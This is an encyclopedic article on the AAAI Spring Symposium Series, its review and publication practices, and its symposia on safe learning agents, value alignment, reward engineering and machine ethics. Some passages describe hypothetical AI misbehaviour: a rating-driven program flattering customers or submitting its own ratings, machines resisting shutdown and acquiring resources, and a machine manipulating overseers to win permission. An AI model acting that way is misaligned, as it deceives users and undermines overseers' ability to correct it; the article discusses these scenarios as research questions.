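# The AAAI Spring Symposium Series and its symposia on AI ethics, safety and social good

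## How the symposia are chosen, held and published

The AAAI Spring Symposium Series is a yearly set of small research meetings on artificial intelligence (AI), held side by side at one site in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each meeting has a single topic and a few dozen participants. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, organises the series. Most of the topics are technical, such as robot navigation or automated theorem proving. Since 2002, a handful of symposia have instead covered ethics, safety and social good, including how to keep a learning machine from doing harm, whether a machine could be a moral agent, and what AI can do for people in need. Many of the papers on those questions were early attempts, so it matters how they were selected and who reviewed them.

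### Origins

The first round of symposia took place no later than the spring of 1988. In the winter of that year, Clancey and Mazzetti published the minutes of an August council meeting in *AAAI News*, the society's news column. At that meeting Hector Levesque, who chaired the symposium committee, went through the changes proposed for the 1989 symposium, which implies that the series already existed.

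The committee wanted more informal interaction, more commentary after the lectures and more students in the discussions. It also wanted everyone to treat the papers as informal and not ready for formal publication. The size of the society's main conference probably influenced these goals. That summer it had drawn 5,588 paying attendees and 96 vendors to Minneapolis–St. Paul, and a crowd that large makes long discussions difficult. The council set aside $60,000 for the symposium and another $15,000 for scholarships.

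The *AAAI News* section of AI Magazine carried reports on the 1989 round. A symposium on "AI and limited rationality" brought together more than fifty scientists and philosophers to discuss how a machine can act rationally when it has too little time and information to work out the best course. They heard 23 papers. In their report, Michael Fehling and Stuart Russell (later one of the best-known advocates of AI safety research) sorted the participants into two camps, though they noted that many leaned both ways. The conservatives wanted to keep general-purpose deliberation and find ways to approximate it, while the radicals wanted to drop it and study efficient, restricted designs. The meeting mostly produced an account of this disagreement and a list of open problems. After that round the council opened enrolment, which had been by invitation only, and noted that the symposia still needed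 more time for discussion.

### From proposal to meeting

AAAI calls for proposals about six months before the symposia. For the series of 31 March to 2 April 2025, proposals were due by 25 October 2024, and AAAI replied around 20 November. A proposal is two to five pages long. It describes the topic and format, gives a preliminary schedule and names an organising committee, preferably of three or more people at different sites. To show that there is an audience, it also lists people who have said they might attend, though they need not commit.

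Two co-chairs of the series, Christopher Geib of Charles River Analytics and Ron Petrick of Heriot-Watt University, reviewed the proposals for 2025 and had about eight places to fill. They also ran the series in 2018, when an associate chair and three members of AAAI's council joined them on the reviewing committee.

The co-chairs look for a topic that interests some part of the membership, a competent committee and a likely turnout of the right size. They also turn away topics that already have a yearly conference or workshop, and this rule shapes the series more than the other criteria do. Skalsky (1994), in *AAAI 1995 Spring & Fall Symposium Call for Proposals*, explained that the spring series served more to nurture interest in a topic than to maintain it over the years. The co-chairs do not always apply this rule strictly. A symposium on combining machine learning with knowledge engineering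 was held in 2019 and returned, under the acronym MAKE, in 2020, 2025 and 2026. Takashi Kido and Keiki Takadama have repeatedly organised a symposium on AI and well-being, each time with a new title.

Once AAAI accepts a proposal for a symposium, the people who submitted it normally become its chairs. They write the call for papers, which AAAI passes on to its members, and decide nearly everything else, including who may attend, who speaks, how long papers may be and how to review them. For 2025, the limits AAAI listed ranged from four pages at a symposium on human-AI collaboration to eight at several others.

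The 2026 round shows how short the timetable can be. AAAI announced it on 4 September 2025 and set a deadline of 24 October for proposals, according to the robot-ethics blog Robophilosophy (*AAAI 2026 Spring Symposium Series*, 2025). One planned symposium was about the risk that robots get worse for their users as companies extract more money from them. Its organisers extended the deadline for papers of two to four pages to 13 February 2026, and on 25 February Mead (2026), in *Bracing for the Enshittification of Embodied AI and Robotics*, was still looking for panellists and posters. The series opened on 7 April, so a paper submitted at the extended deadline would have been presented less than eight weeks later. AAAI's final list of seven symposia does not include this one, and it may never have taken place.

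The meeting lasts two and a half days. In 2018 AAAI scheduled four ninety-minute sessions on the Monday, four on the Tuesday and two on the Wednesday morning. These total fifteen hours, compared with six for a one-day workshop on the same timetable. The extra time allows more discussion and longer talks. At one symposium in 2019, each invited speaker had an hour and each paper half an hour. AAAI expects each participant to stay in the same symposium throughout, but people from different symposia can meet at a reception and a plenary session in the evenings. For 2025 AAAI ruled out remote presentations, though organisers could ask for a livestream for remote viewers.

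AAAI aims for 40 to 75 people in each symposium (in 2018 it aimed for 40 to 60). Eight symposia of that size would have 320 to 600 people in total, far fewer than the main conference. The main conference also covers all of AI and has a more elaborate selection process. For example, AAAI has scheduled time for authors to respond to their reviewers before the final decisions for the next conference, in Montréal from 16 to 23 February 2027.

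Members paid $345 to attend in 2018, non-members $520 and student members $175. Prices seem to have risen modestly since then, judging by the autumn meetings of November 2026. AAAI's *2026 Fall Symposium Series* (2026) lists early registration at $395, $560 and $225 for the same three groups, and later registration at $100 more.

Those autumn meetings belong to a separate series, the Fall Symposium Series, which has the same format and the same kind of call but meets in November, in recent years in Arlington, Virginia. The 2005 symposium on machine ethics, the founding meeting of that field, was part of the Fall series, not the Spring series. AAAI also runs a Summer series, which met in Seoul in June 2026 (AAAI, 2026).

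### Away from Stanford

The Spring series met at Stanford University for decades, for many years in a building known as the History Corner. In March 2020 AAAI cancelled the physical meeting because of the pandemic and offered organisers a replacement in Washington that November. The symposia returned to campus in 2022, but in 2023 Stanford did not have enough staff to host them, according to Robophilosophy's *AAAI 2023 Spring Symposia in San Fran*, and AAAI moved them to the Hyatt Regency at San Francisco Airport. AAAI returned to the History Corner in 2024 but has not met there since.

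The 2025 series took place at the Marriott Waterfront in Burlingame, a town next to the airport. According to the proceedings (AAAI, 2026), the 2026 series was held there too, but the organisers of a symposium on business, in AAAI's *AI in Business*, directed people to the Hyatt Regency in the same town. The Hyatt is perhaps more likely, because the proceedings also abbreviate the 2026 series as "SSS-25", which suggests that someone reused the previous year's text.

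Robophilosophy regretted the move, reported that efforts to find another university site in the Bay Area had failed, and urged AAAI to return to Stanford in 2027. It is unclear whether there will be a 2027 series. No call for one could be found by early December 2026, although AAAI may just be late. In each of the two previous years, the deadline for proposals had passed by late October.

### Who publishes the papers

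In the 1990s the organisers prepared "working notes" for the participants, and each symposium's chairs could choose whether to let AAAI issue them afterwards as a technical report. AAAI lists spring reports from 1992 onwards. It describes them as collections of unpublished, generally preliminary papers and says they do not constitute formal publication. The older reports have numbers such as SS-02-07, the seventh report of the 2002 Spring Symposium. In 2018 AAAI put the papers of all seven symposia into one online volume, SS-18 (AAAI 2018). That volume has been free to read since the summer of 2021, according to Robophilosophy's *AI and Society*.

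SS-18 was the last of its kind for some years. From 2019, AAAI left publication to the organisers of each symposium. It seems never to have explained why, and the change is visible mainly in its calls. In the call for spring 2018, AAAI promised to prepare and distribute technical reports. In the call for autumn 2019, it asked organisers to collect the papers for the participants "(and possible publication)". By the spring call for 2021, it required only a short review of each symposium for its magazine. Organisers told authors about the change themselves. Those of a symposium on AI and the physical sciences wrote in their *call for participation 2020* that AAAI "no longer handles proceedings".

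Whether and how papers were published now depended on each symposium's organisers. Of the nine symposia in spring 2019, the organisers of those on privacy and on knowledge engineering promised to publish papers through CEUR-WS, a free online service for workshop proceedings. The organisers of another, on autonomous machines, planned a book. The announcement for a symposium on causal reasoning, whose organisers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, did not mention publication.

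The main complaint about these years comes from the blog Robophilosophy. Its posts are unsigned, but it belongs to Oliver Bendel, who works on machine ethics at the School of Business FHNW in Switzerland and regularly takes part in the series, with papers in 2018, 2022 and 2024 among others. According to the blog, some organisers were negligent or uninterested and published no proceedings, and the authors did not know this in advance. They lost money as well as a publication, because many universities pay for travel and fees only when a conference leads to a publication. According to the post, the decline of the series began with this decision, and the pandemic then made things worse.

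It is hard to say how often this happened. Bendel names no symposium and gives no count, and he was an interested party. dblp, an index of computer science literature, lists proceedings for several symposia of 2019 and 2020, so a fair number of organisers did publish them. Some were slow. The papers from a March 2022 symposium on well-being, two of them by Bendel and co-authors, came out in mid-November. Bendel's account is still believable, because organisers are volunteers, producing a volume of proceedings is tedious, and AAAI no longer required one.

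AAAI resumed publishing the symposium papers itself in 2024. The 2026 proceedings appeared on 19 May, less than six weeks after the meeting closed. Central publication does not guarantee that every symposium will publish papers, and the table of contents of the 2026 volume has headings for only four of the seven symposia.

### How far to trust a symposium paper

AAAI has asked for "speculative work and work in progress, as well as completed work" in nearly the same words since at least 1994. An organiser who accepts a paper on those terms is judging that it will start a good discussion, which is a lower standard than judging it correct. That standard is sensible for a meeting of this sort, but someone who finds the paper years later can easily fail to realise it was applied.

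Symposia differ in how closely they review papers. The 2019 privacy symposium used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. The organisers of a symposium on open science reviewed submissions themselves. The organisers of the symposium on autonomous machines asked for either a finished paper or an abstract of a page or two, and announced no review procedure. Papers from all three appear in bibliographies as "AAAI Spring Symposium" papers, without distinction.

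The newer volumes look more solid than the old technical reports because they have an ISBN, permanent identifiers for the papers and a uniform layout. Robophilosophy praised the "excellent quality assurance process" that came with the return to central publication. But the checks that AAAI describes for its own editors cover only file formats, metadata and appearance. The organisers, and any reviewers they find, still have to judge whether an argument holds up.

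This affects some kinds of paper more than others. A reader can check a proof or a philosophical argument step by step without relying on a referee. With an experiment or a prototype, the reader depends much more on the authors' care, so it makes sense to treat the result as provisional until a fuller version or a replication appears.

### Terms

*Machine ethics* is the study of how a machine could follow moral principles or reason about them. It is distinct from the ethics of the people who build and use machines, although symposia with "ethics" in the title tend to mix the two.

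A *moral agent* is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does, and a *moral patient* is one whose interests others have to take into account. An ordinary adult is both. A baby is only a moral patient, and most people would say the same of a dog. Agents that are not patients are much harder to find, though some philosophers suggest companies. The 2016 and 2018 symposia are interesting partly because a robot might turn out to be an agent but not a patient.

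In computer science, an "agent" is a program or robot that acts, and the term has no moral meaning. *Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, which its designers choose and can choose badly. *Value alignment*, a concern of the safety symposia of 2002 and 2014, means making an agent's objectives agree with those of the people it acts for. *AI for social good*, the theme of a 2017 symposium, means applying AI to problems such as poverty, public health and conservation.

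## Safety of learning and self-improving agents

The Spring series held symposia on making artificial agents safe in 2002 and 2014, but "safe" meant something different at each. In 2002 it mostly meant that an agent that keeps learning after people have started to rely on it should remain predictable. In 2014 the organisers were considering a far more capable agent that improves its own design, and they worried that it might pursue bad goals even if it behaved predictably.

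### Learning without surprises

AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*, the technical report of the 2002 symposium, contains ten papers on subjects as varied as car dashboards and monkeys. Several start from the difficulty that a program that learns is useful because its behaviour changes, but people find changing behaviour harder to rely on. Bryson and Hauser (2001) write in *What Monkeys See and Don't Do* that "safe" and "adaptive" are generally in opposition.

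Bryson and Hauser looked to animals for a solution. Some adult primates, shown food in a transparent box that is open on only one side, repeatedly reach straight for the food and hit the wall. Cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys, can learn to go round to the opening if they practise first on an opaque box. Bryson and Hauser suggested that this stubbornness might be useful, because an animal that clings to its habits seldom loses one that works. They wanted to build agents with similar limits and accepted that these would sometimes miss a better way of doing things. They had not built any when they wrote their abstract, which summarises a grant application, and they warn the organisers in it that they will probably withdraw if the application is not funded.

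Engineers at Motorola faced a more practical version of the problem when planning a system that would warn distracted drivers and adapt to each driver's skills and preferences. In *Safe Adaptation in an Automotive Vehicle*, Miller, Massey and Gardner defined the system as safe if it made drivers no more likely to choose wrongly than they would be without it. Whenever the learning component produced a new version of some part, the old version would run alongside it until there was enough experience to trust the new one. They did not specify how much experience that would take.

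*Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!*, another of the 2002 papers, went further and rejected reinforcement learning. It defined safe learning agents as those whose learned behaviour people can predict and analyse, whereas in reinforcement learning the behaviour emerges from training and nobody writes it down. It argued that designers should instead use methods that learn explicit logical rules, such as inductive logic programming, which derives general rules from examples. The argument has some merit, because an engineer can read a rule such as "if the road is wet, brake earlier" but can do very little with ten thousand learned numbers.

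But an experiment in the same volume suggests that logical rules are not enough. It used FOIL, an algorithm that learns logical rules people can inspect, to guide the search of Blackbox, a planning program that had done well in competitions. People expect a program that has learned something to solve at least the problems it could solve before. A "sandbox" protocol for learning is meant to ensure this, but it does not suit an agent that must use what it has learned almost immediately. When Blackbox learned incrementally, as such an agent would have to, the learned rules severely reduced the number of problems it could solve.

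### A guarantee for reinforcement learning

At the symposium, Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst also answered the claim that reinforcement learning cannot be safe. They kept the learning algorithm and restricted the actions it could choose from. They had already been working on this idea in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto, 2000), which proposed combining reinforcement learning with the Lyapunov function, a standard tool of control engineering.

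A Lyapunov function assigns every state of a system a number that measures how far the system is from its goal. For a machine, this number is often a quantity of energy rather than a literal distance. In Perkins and Barto's method, the designer allows the agent only actions that lower the number by at least a fixed amount.

Suppose the agent starts at 10 and every allowed action lowers the number by at least 0.5. After k steps the number is at most 10 − 0.5k, so the agent arrives within 20 steps, whichever allowed actions it picks. Without a fixed minimum, it might never arrive. The number could fall by 1, then by 1/2, then by 1/4 and so on, and because these falls never add up to more than 2, the number would stay above 8. Because allowed actions never raise the number, an agent that starts at 10 also cannot enter a dangerous state if all such states have values above 10.

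The agent can still learn which routes are better. If some of the allowed actions lower the number by 2, it can discover by trial and error how to arrive in five steps. Even an untrained agent that chooses at random gets there within 20. This limit matters because a reinforcement learner has to try actions whose results it does not know, and without restrictions, this can be the most dangerous stage of its operation. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002), the journal version that followed in December, had the agent switch among ready-made controllers designed to keep it safe in whatever order it used them.

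At the symposium, Perkins and Barto demonstrated the method on several pendulum problems. To swing a pendulum upright with a weak motor, a designer can measure the distance to the goal by the energy the pendulum still lacks, since the motor adds energy whenever it pushes in the direction of motion. The energy stops rising if the motor holds the pendulum still at an angle where its push just balances gravity, so the designer has to rule that case out. The journal version covered four control problems. In simulation, the agents performed reasonably throughout training, including at the start, and also learned faster, presumably because they had fewer bad options to try.

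So a reinforcement learner can come with a proof, and the case for using only logic-based learners fails in its general form. The proof has a price, though. Someone has to supply the Lyapunov function and know the system well enough to tell which actions lower it. Physics provides this for a pendulum, but nobody has such a function for an assistant that answers email. The method also takes the goal as given. It became a busy research topic only much later: according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), most of the literature dates from 2017 onwards. (A barrier function serves to keep a system out of a forbidden region.)

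### Value alignment in 2002

One paper from the 2002 symposium, *User-Agent Value Alignment* (Shapiro and Shachter, 2002), did deal with the goal. It started from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal, such as a homeowner, delegates work to an agent, such as a builder, who has different interests and whom the principal cannot fully trust. The usual remedy is an incentive, such as a bonus for finishing on time. When the agent is a machine, its designer can write the incentive as a reward function. But the user and the machine perceive different things. For example, a self-driving car has no sensor for whether a passenger feels sick, though the passenger cares about it.

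Shapiro and Shachter looked for conditions under which a user could trust an agent. In *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, a paper for a spring symposium the following year, Shapiro and Gervasio described two kinds of alignment. An agent is *structurally* aligned when it can affect the user's utility only through features that also enter its own reward. It is *functionally* aligned when it always chooses the action that the user would prefer. If an agent is structurally aligned, its designer can make it functionally aligned by setting the rewards correctly.

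The mathematics is short. Let x be what the agent perceives, y the situation as the user cares about it, and U(y) the user's utility. Structural alignment means that once x is known, the agent's action carries no further information about y. The designer then sets the reward to

R(x) = E[U(y) | x],

which is the utility the user expects, on average, when the agent perceives x. For any action, the average reward now equals the average utility, so an agent that ranks its actions by reward ranks them as the user would.

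In the car example, an accelerometer could stand in for nausea. Suppose the user values a comfortable trip at 10 and a queasy one at 2. If hard driving makes the user sick half the time, the reward for driving hard should be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If gentle driving makes the user sick one time in ten, the reward for driving gently should be 9.2, so the car will drive gently. Without the accelerometer, two trips of the same length of time would earn the same reward however rough they were.

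Shapiro and Shachter proved by construction that a designer can always create the necessary conditions. As a last resort, the designer can let x include everything the agent observes and does. Because x then contains the agent's actions, they cannot affect the user in a way that x leaves out. The designer asks the user how good each possible x would be and records the answers. Shapiro and Gervasio called the result a "be all you can be" guarantee, meaning that the agent will do everything it can for the user and that the user knows this before the agent is deployed.

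This reasoning is sound but less useful than it seems, because the number of questions grows very quickly. An agent with ten yes-or-no sensors can have 1,024 readings at one moment and about a billion sequences over three moments. Shapiro and Gervasio conceded that the assessment can become very large without good stand-in features and said they were looking for ways to reduce it. But using a stand-in feature, such as acceleration for nausea, brings back the risk that the full list avoids, because the link between the two may fail in conditions nobody tested.

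The construction also assumes that the user has a stable utility for every situation and can judge how likely each outcome is. If the user is wrong about what makes people sick, the agent will act on the mistake. The proof concerns only one user, so other drivers count only as far as that user cares about them.

Shapiro and his colleagues also ran experiments with driving agents, which are perhaps more persuasive than their theorem. They simulated a three-lane motorway with several hundred cars, one of which ran Icarus, a language for programming agents that learn. They gave this car the same driving skill every time and changed only the reward. A "safe" driver learned to keep its distance, although this meant straying furthest from its target speed. A "goldfish" driver, penalised for every manoeuvre as if it were carrying a fishbowl, ended up following other cars closely. A "reckless" driver,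 rewarded for near misses, sought them out but could not hit the car in front, because the driving program overrode the learned preferences and braked.

As in Perkins and Barto's solution, the designer fixes which actions are allowed, and the agent learns only how to choose among them. This restriction did not reduce performance here. The structured program had 24 combinations of state and action to learn about, while an unstructured version had more than 20,000. The structured agent learned roughly a hundred times faster and was still ahead after 250,000 iterations.

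A follow-up paper at a 2004 spring symposium on how people work with autonomous systems over long periods turned the theory into a method for building agents. Perceived risk was holding back the use of autonomous systems, and the paper treated this risk as more a communication problem than a skill problem. An agent with a better representation of its user's interests would make fewer choices with unintended effects.

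### Safe goals for machines that improve themselves

Mark Waser of the Digital Wisdom Institute chaired the second safety symposium, at Stanford on 24–26 March 2014. Its call for papers, *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems & Self-Improvement*, was about "seed AI", a program that reaches human-level intelligence by repeatedly improving itself. The organisers wanted such a system to have extensive knowledge of itself and safe or moral motives. They asked for implementable designs and considered arguments about subjective consciousness off-topic.

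Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contributed *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*. The principle is that as reinforcement learners become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes more important and more difficult. It becomes more important because people supervise the agents less and the agents can do more damage, and more difficult because a capable agent has more ways to get the reward. For example, if a company rewards a customer-service program according to its customers' ratings, a simple program can raise its ratings only by giving better answers. A more capable one could flatter customers, discourage unhappy ones from rating it or submit ratings itself.

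Dewey's principle is consistent with the 2002 theorem but makes it much less reassuring. A suitable reward function may always exist, but finding it gets harder as the agent's range of actions grows. AI safety researchers later used Dewey's phrase for the narrower question of how a more capable overseer should evaluate an agent's work so that the agent does best by making good decisions. The subject still seems to lack a field of its own, judging by *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a recent appeal from a researcher who expects AI research to return to reinforcement-learning agents.

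Not everyone at the symposium thought that such dangers were real. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacked a family of scenarios in which a machine told to make people happy does something monstrous, such as putting them all on a drip. Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, argued roughly as follows:

1. The nanny must be superintelligent, or people would simply stop it.
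2. A superintelligent machine knows that its own reasoning can go wrong. Some of its concepts are vague, its knowledge goes out of date, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short.
3. The programmers tell the nanny that its plan violates their intentions, and that a plan like this is a perfect example of such an error.
4. In the scenario the nanny carries on regardless. This makes sense only if it treats its conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
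5. A machine that knows it is fallible and acts as though it were infallible contradicts itself, so the nanny of the scenario is incoherent.

The fourth step is the weak point. The nanny could be humble about its reasoning and still carry on, provided its goal is happiness as the programmers coded it rather than as they meant it. Their protest is good evidence that they wanted something else, but not that the drip would fail to maximise the quantity in the code. Similarly, a tax lawyer may understand perfectly what a legislature intended and still use the loophole, without making any error of logic.

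Loosemore quotes a reply that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made to an earlier critic. Yudkowsky argued that a machine will not be kind unless someone programs it to be, but that people imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine" which reads its own code and reinterprets it kindly where the programmer made a mistake.

Loosemore answered that the programmers could add code that checks the machine's plans with them. Yudkowsky liked the idea but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why it would do that without checking first, as it was supposed to. The two seem to be talking about different designs. A rule that forbids the machine to act without permission removes options, as Perkins and Barto's restrictions do, whereas a goal of maximising satisfaction leaves every option open, including the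 bad ones. Loosemore's objection holds if the checking code forbids actions without permission, although someone would still have to define "permission" so that the machine could not obtain it by manipulation.

Loosemore also argued that the scenarios presuppose a particular architecture, a logic engine with its goals written down in one place. He preferred what he called swarm relaxation, in which very many small elements adjust to one another and no single goal statement can ruin everything. He pointed out that there were no working general intelligences of the logical kind, but about seven billion of the other kind, namely humans. He was right to doubt that capable AI would be a logic engine, since today's language models are neural networks and much closer to his alternative. But humans are an awkward example for his argument, because plenty of people know exactly what others want from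 them and do something else.

Loosemore also expected a badly designed machine to notice the contradiction and rebuild itself. He wrote in the symposium paper that it would "make itself safe". In the version he posted online, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he wrote more cautiously that it would become less unstable and "(probably) safer". Even that is doubtful, because a machine would judge any redesign by the goals it already has. It might well correct its overconfidence and then pursue the same goals more competently.

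When Loosemore posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the drip and similar scenarios were only illustrations. Designers can probably guard against any one failure they have thought of, but they cannot expect to think of them all. That reply has some merit, but it also makes the worry hard to refute, since rebutting one scenario does not rebut the others. Steve Omohundro, whose work Loosemore also criticized, gave an invited talk at the same symposium. His 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* argued that almost any goal-driven system will resist being switched off and try to acquire resources unless its designers take special precautions.

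### Aligned enough to delegate

Shapiro and Shachter asked how to make an agent fully aligned. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) returns to the principal-agent problem and asks when a user should delegate to an agent that is not fully aligned. The answer depends on how far the agent's values differ from the user's, how accurate its beliefs are and which actions are open to it (its "reach"). To trust an agent regardless of the problem, the user needs near-perfect alignment and complete confidence in the agent's beliefs, which people rarely have. For a particular kind of problem, delegation can make sense even when the values differ substantially.

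A made-up example shows why. A user working alone can expect a result worth 5. An agent finds an option worth 10 to the user in 80 cases out of 100, but in the other 20 it pursues its own goals and delivers a result worth 1. The average is 8.2, so the user should delegate despite the misalignment. But suppose that in two of the 80 good cases the agent instead does something worth −200 to the user. The average falls to 4, and the user does better alone. Two such cases in a hundred are enough to reverse the decision, and a short trial would probably not include any of them.

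The calculation still includes only one user, a restriction that Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, objects to in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). He treats alignment as a question of governance, which means asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve that. For example, a shopping assistant may serve its maker well but its user badly. On his view, calling it simply "aligned" leaves out what people most need to know, which is whom it serves.

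Recent symposia have moved towards engineering and towards groups of agents. In November 2025, the Fall series included one symposium on engineering safety-critical AI systems and another on assessing the trustworthiness and risks of AI in difficult settings. The Spring series had returned to safety in 2018 as part of a wider symposium on ethics and trustworthiness, and in April 2026 it held a symposium called Multi-Agent System Safety and Teamwork. The 2002 volume already had a paper related to this subject, on the "social pathologies" of adaptive agents.

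The older guarantees can fail when several agents act together. If one agent may only move a room's temperature towards 20 degrees and another may only move it towards 16, both can obey their restrictions and the room may never settle at either temperature. It is unclear what the 2026 participants thought about such problems, because the central volume of proceedings has no section for their symposium. Any papers the organisers published must have appeared elsewhere.

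## Machines as moral agents and moral patients

The Spring series took up machine ethics late. AAAI's Fall series held the field's founding symposium in 2005, and two of its organisers, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, edited the resulting book, *Machine Ethics* (2011). In 2012, a congress in Birmingham in honour of Alan Turing included *The Machine Question*, a symposium on whether a machine could be a legitimate moral agent or moral patient.

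The Spring series took up that question at Stanford on 21–23 March 2016, in a symposium called Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents. *Reports of the AAAI 2016 Spring Symposium Series* (Amato, Amir and colleagues, 2017) covers it and six other symposia. The Fall series had taken up the question more than ten years earlier, although the 2002 spring symposium had published a paper on the related topic of value alignment.

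AAAI's *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents* (2016) lists fourteen papers, on subjects ranging from the ethical use of drones to software that writes stories with a moral. Some contributors were impatient with theory. Oliver Bendel, for example, warned that machine ethics would not benefit from fifty years of talk instead of results.

### A decision tree for a robot car

In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, Bendel proposed starting with machines that follow a few rules in the situations they were built for. His examples include a chatbot that responds to talk of suicide with the emergency number for the user's country and a robot vacuum cleaner that spares small animals. He set aside harder cases, such as a car that has to choose which of two people to hit.

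A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In Bendel's method, the designer picks one task, lists the actions open to the machine and then looks for the questions that should lead to each. Next to a question, the designer writes down the assumptions behind it and labels them as moral, economic or operational. The moral ones are compulsory. Bendel's main example is a car that brakes for animals as well as people:

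1. Is there an object in the lane less than 40 metres ahead? If not, the car drives on.
2. Is it a human being? If so, the car makes an emergency stop.
3. Is it an animal? If so, the response depends on the species. The car avoids hitting larger animals and gives rare ones special consideration, but it does not brake for insects or molluscs.
4. If it is a lifeless thing, the car brakes when the thing is big enough to damage the car or endanger the passengers.

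The annotations are most useful for rules like the exemption for insects, because someone who dislikes the rule can see which assumption to dispute. In this case the assumption is economic, since a car that braked for insects would hardly move in summer.

Bendel admits that the tree should use a formula instead of a fixed 40 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes hard needs about 55 metres to stop even if it reacts instantly, so a car that followed the tree literally would hit the pedestrian. He also concedes that a small object such as a nail can do a lot of damage. Another concession is that many people would rather run over a giant tarantula than a kitten, whereas the tree considers only things like size and rarity. He thinks this may be an advantage, because ugly animals deserve protection too.

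The tree is easy to inspect because the designer made all the moral judgments in advance and the car only classifies what is in front of it. For the same reason, the tree does not help in situations the designer did not anticipate.

### Fast intuition and slow reasons

Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan wanted robots that could cope with such situations. His *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots* (2016) starts from the textbook view that a rational agent maximises its own expected utility. If everyone does that, everyone can end up worse off, as when each herder puts too many animals on a shared pasture. Kuipers regards moral rules as a way out of such traps. For example, the rule of driving on the right restricts every driver a little but lets all of them go faster.

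Kuipers's design borrows from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and works at three speeds. The fastest is a set of ready-made rules that respond at once to patterns in the situation and fall under Haidt's six "foundations" of moral intuition, such as care versus harm and fairness versus cheating. A slower process of reasoning then builds a justification for the response. Over years, people's judgments and justifications influence one another, and what a society learns becomes part of its fast rules. Kuipers thinks this reconciles utilitarian ethics with its rival, rule-based ethics. The system's purpose is to make everyone better off, but an agent follows rules in the moment because it has no time to calculate.

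Kuipers applies this to three well-known thought experiments in which one death would save five people. Most people would divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person. Far fewer would push a large man off a footbridge to stop it, and fewer still would let a surgeon kill a healthy patient for his organs. Kuipers conjectures that people are thinking about what happens once others find out. If surgeons may sacrifice someone who has come in for a colonoscopy, people will avoid colonoscopies, and more of them will die of undetected cancer than the organs could save. This is a good argument against a public policy of sacrificing patients, but a weaker one against a surgeon who is sure of never being caught, and most people would presumably object to that surgeon too.

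Kuipers also says that a self-driving car should pass parked vehicles slowly, in a way that everyone can see is careful, in case a child runs out. He thinks people are wrong to focus on whom the car should protect once it is too late to stop, because by then there is no right answer. His advice is sound and would prevent many of these accidents. Developers still have to write or train the software that determines what the car does when it cannot stop in time.

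A more serious problem is that Haidt's model describes how people actually judge, including their bad habits. In the model, people reason mostly to defend a verdict they have already reached by intuition, and their reasoning rarely changes it. A robot built this way might brake for one reason and report another. After an accident, investigators need the real reason, which they could read directly from Bendel's decision tree.

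In 2016 Kuipers could not have built the system, because computer vision could not recognise moral content. It might have identified a man clubbing a seal as harm, but not three girls laughing at a fourth. He was right to expect significant progress within a decade, since current AI models can describe both scenes. In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, Kuipers (2018) emphasised trust more. He argued that agents which maximise their own utility tend to exploit other people's vulnerabilities and so destroy the trust that cooperation needs.

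### The price of an apology

Tom Lenaerts, Luis Martinez-Vaquero, The Anh Han and Luís Moniz Pereira asked which kinds of behaviour would spread in a population of software agents that interact repeatedly.

Their model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. A player therefore earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In a simulated population of 100, agents tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own.

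*Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness* (Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2016) summarised earlier experiments in which an agent could propose an agreement to cooperate. Proposing lowered an agent's payoff by 0.25, and an agent that broke the agreement owed compensation of 4. Agents also made random mistakes. The most successful strategy was to propose an agreement, keep it and, after any breach, defect in revenge for the rest of the game. This did better than tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Lenaerts and colleagues did not want software to behave like this, because people would constantly have to settle quarrels between their agents.

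They then let agents apologise, at a price. With one move in ten going wrong, the outcome depended on that price:

- When an apology cost less than about 1, agents that kept defecting and apologising took over, and there was less cooperation than with revenge alone.
- When it cost somewhat more than 1, agents that apologised for their mistakes spread, and cooperation rose above the level that revenge had achieved.
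- When it cost far too much, revenge became the better strategy again.

The lower threshold makes sense because defecting against a cooperator earns exactly 1 more than cooperating does. An agent that defects and apologises gets 1.5 a round if the apology reduces its payoff by 0.5, compared with 1 for cooperating. If the apology reduces its payoff by 1.5, the agent gets only 0.5.

The group's other idea was to give agents guilt. In *Guilt for Non-Humans*, a paper for the same symposium, Pereira, Han and colleagues predicted that guilt would speed up the emergence of cooperation. They outlined a test in which half of the defecting agents would start with guilt and half without, but reported no results. A year later, in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) ran a somewhat different model. Each agent had a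 counter that went up when it did wrong, and a guilty agent had to give up some of its payoff to bring the counter down. The games lasted ten rounds, with the payoffs given above. The main strategy of interest was a repentant one, which defects once, gives up payoff because of its guilt, and cooperates from then on.

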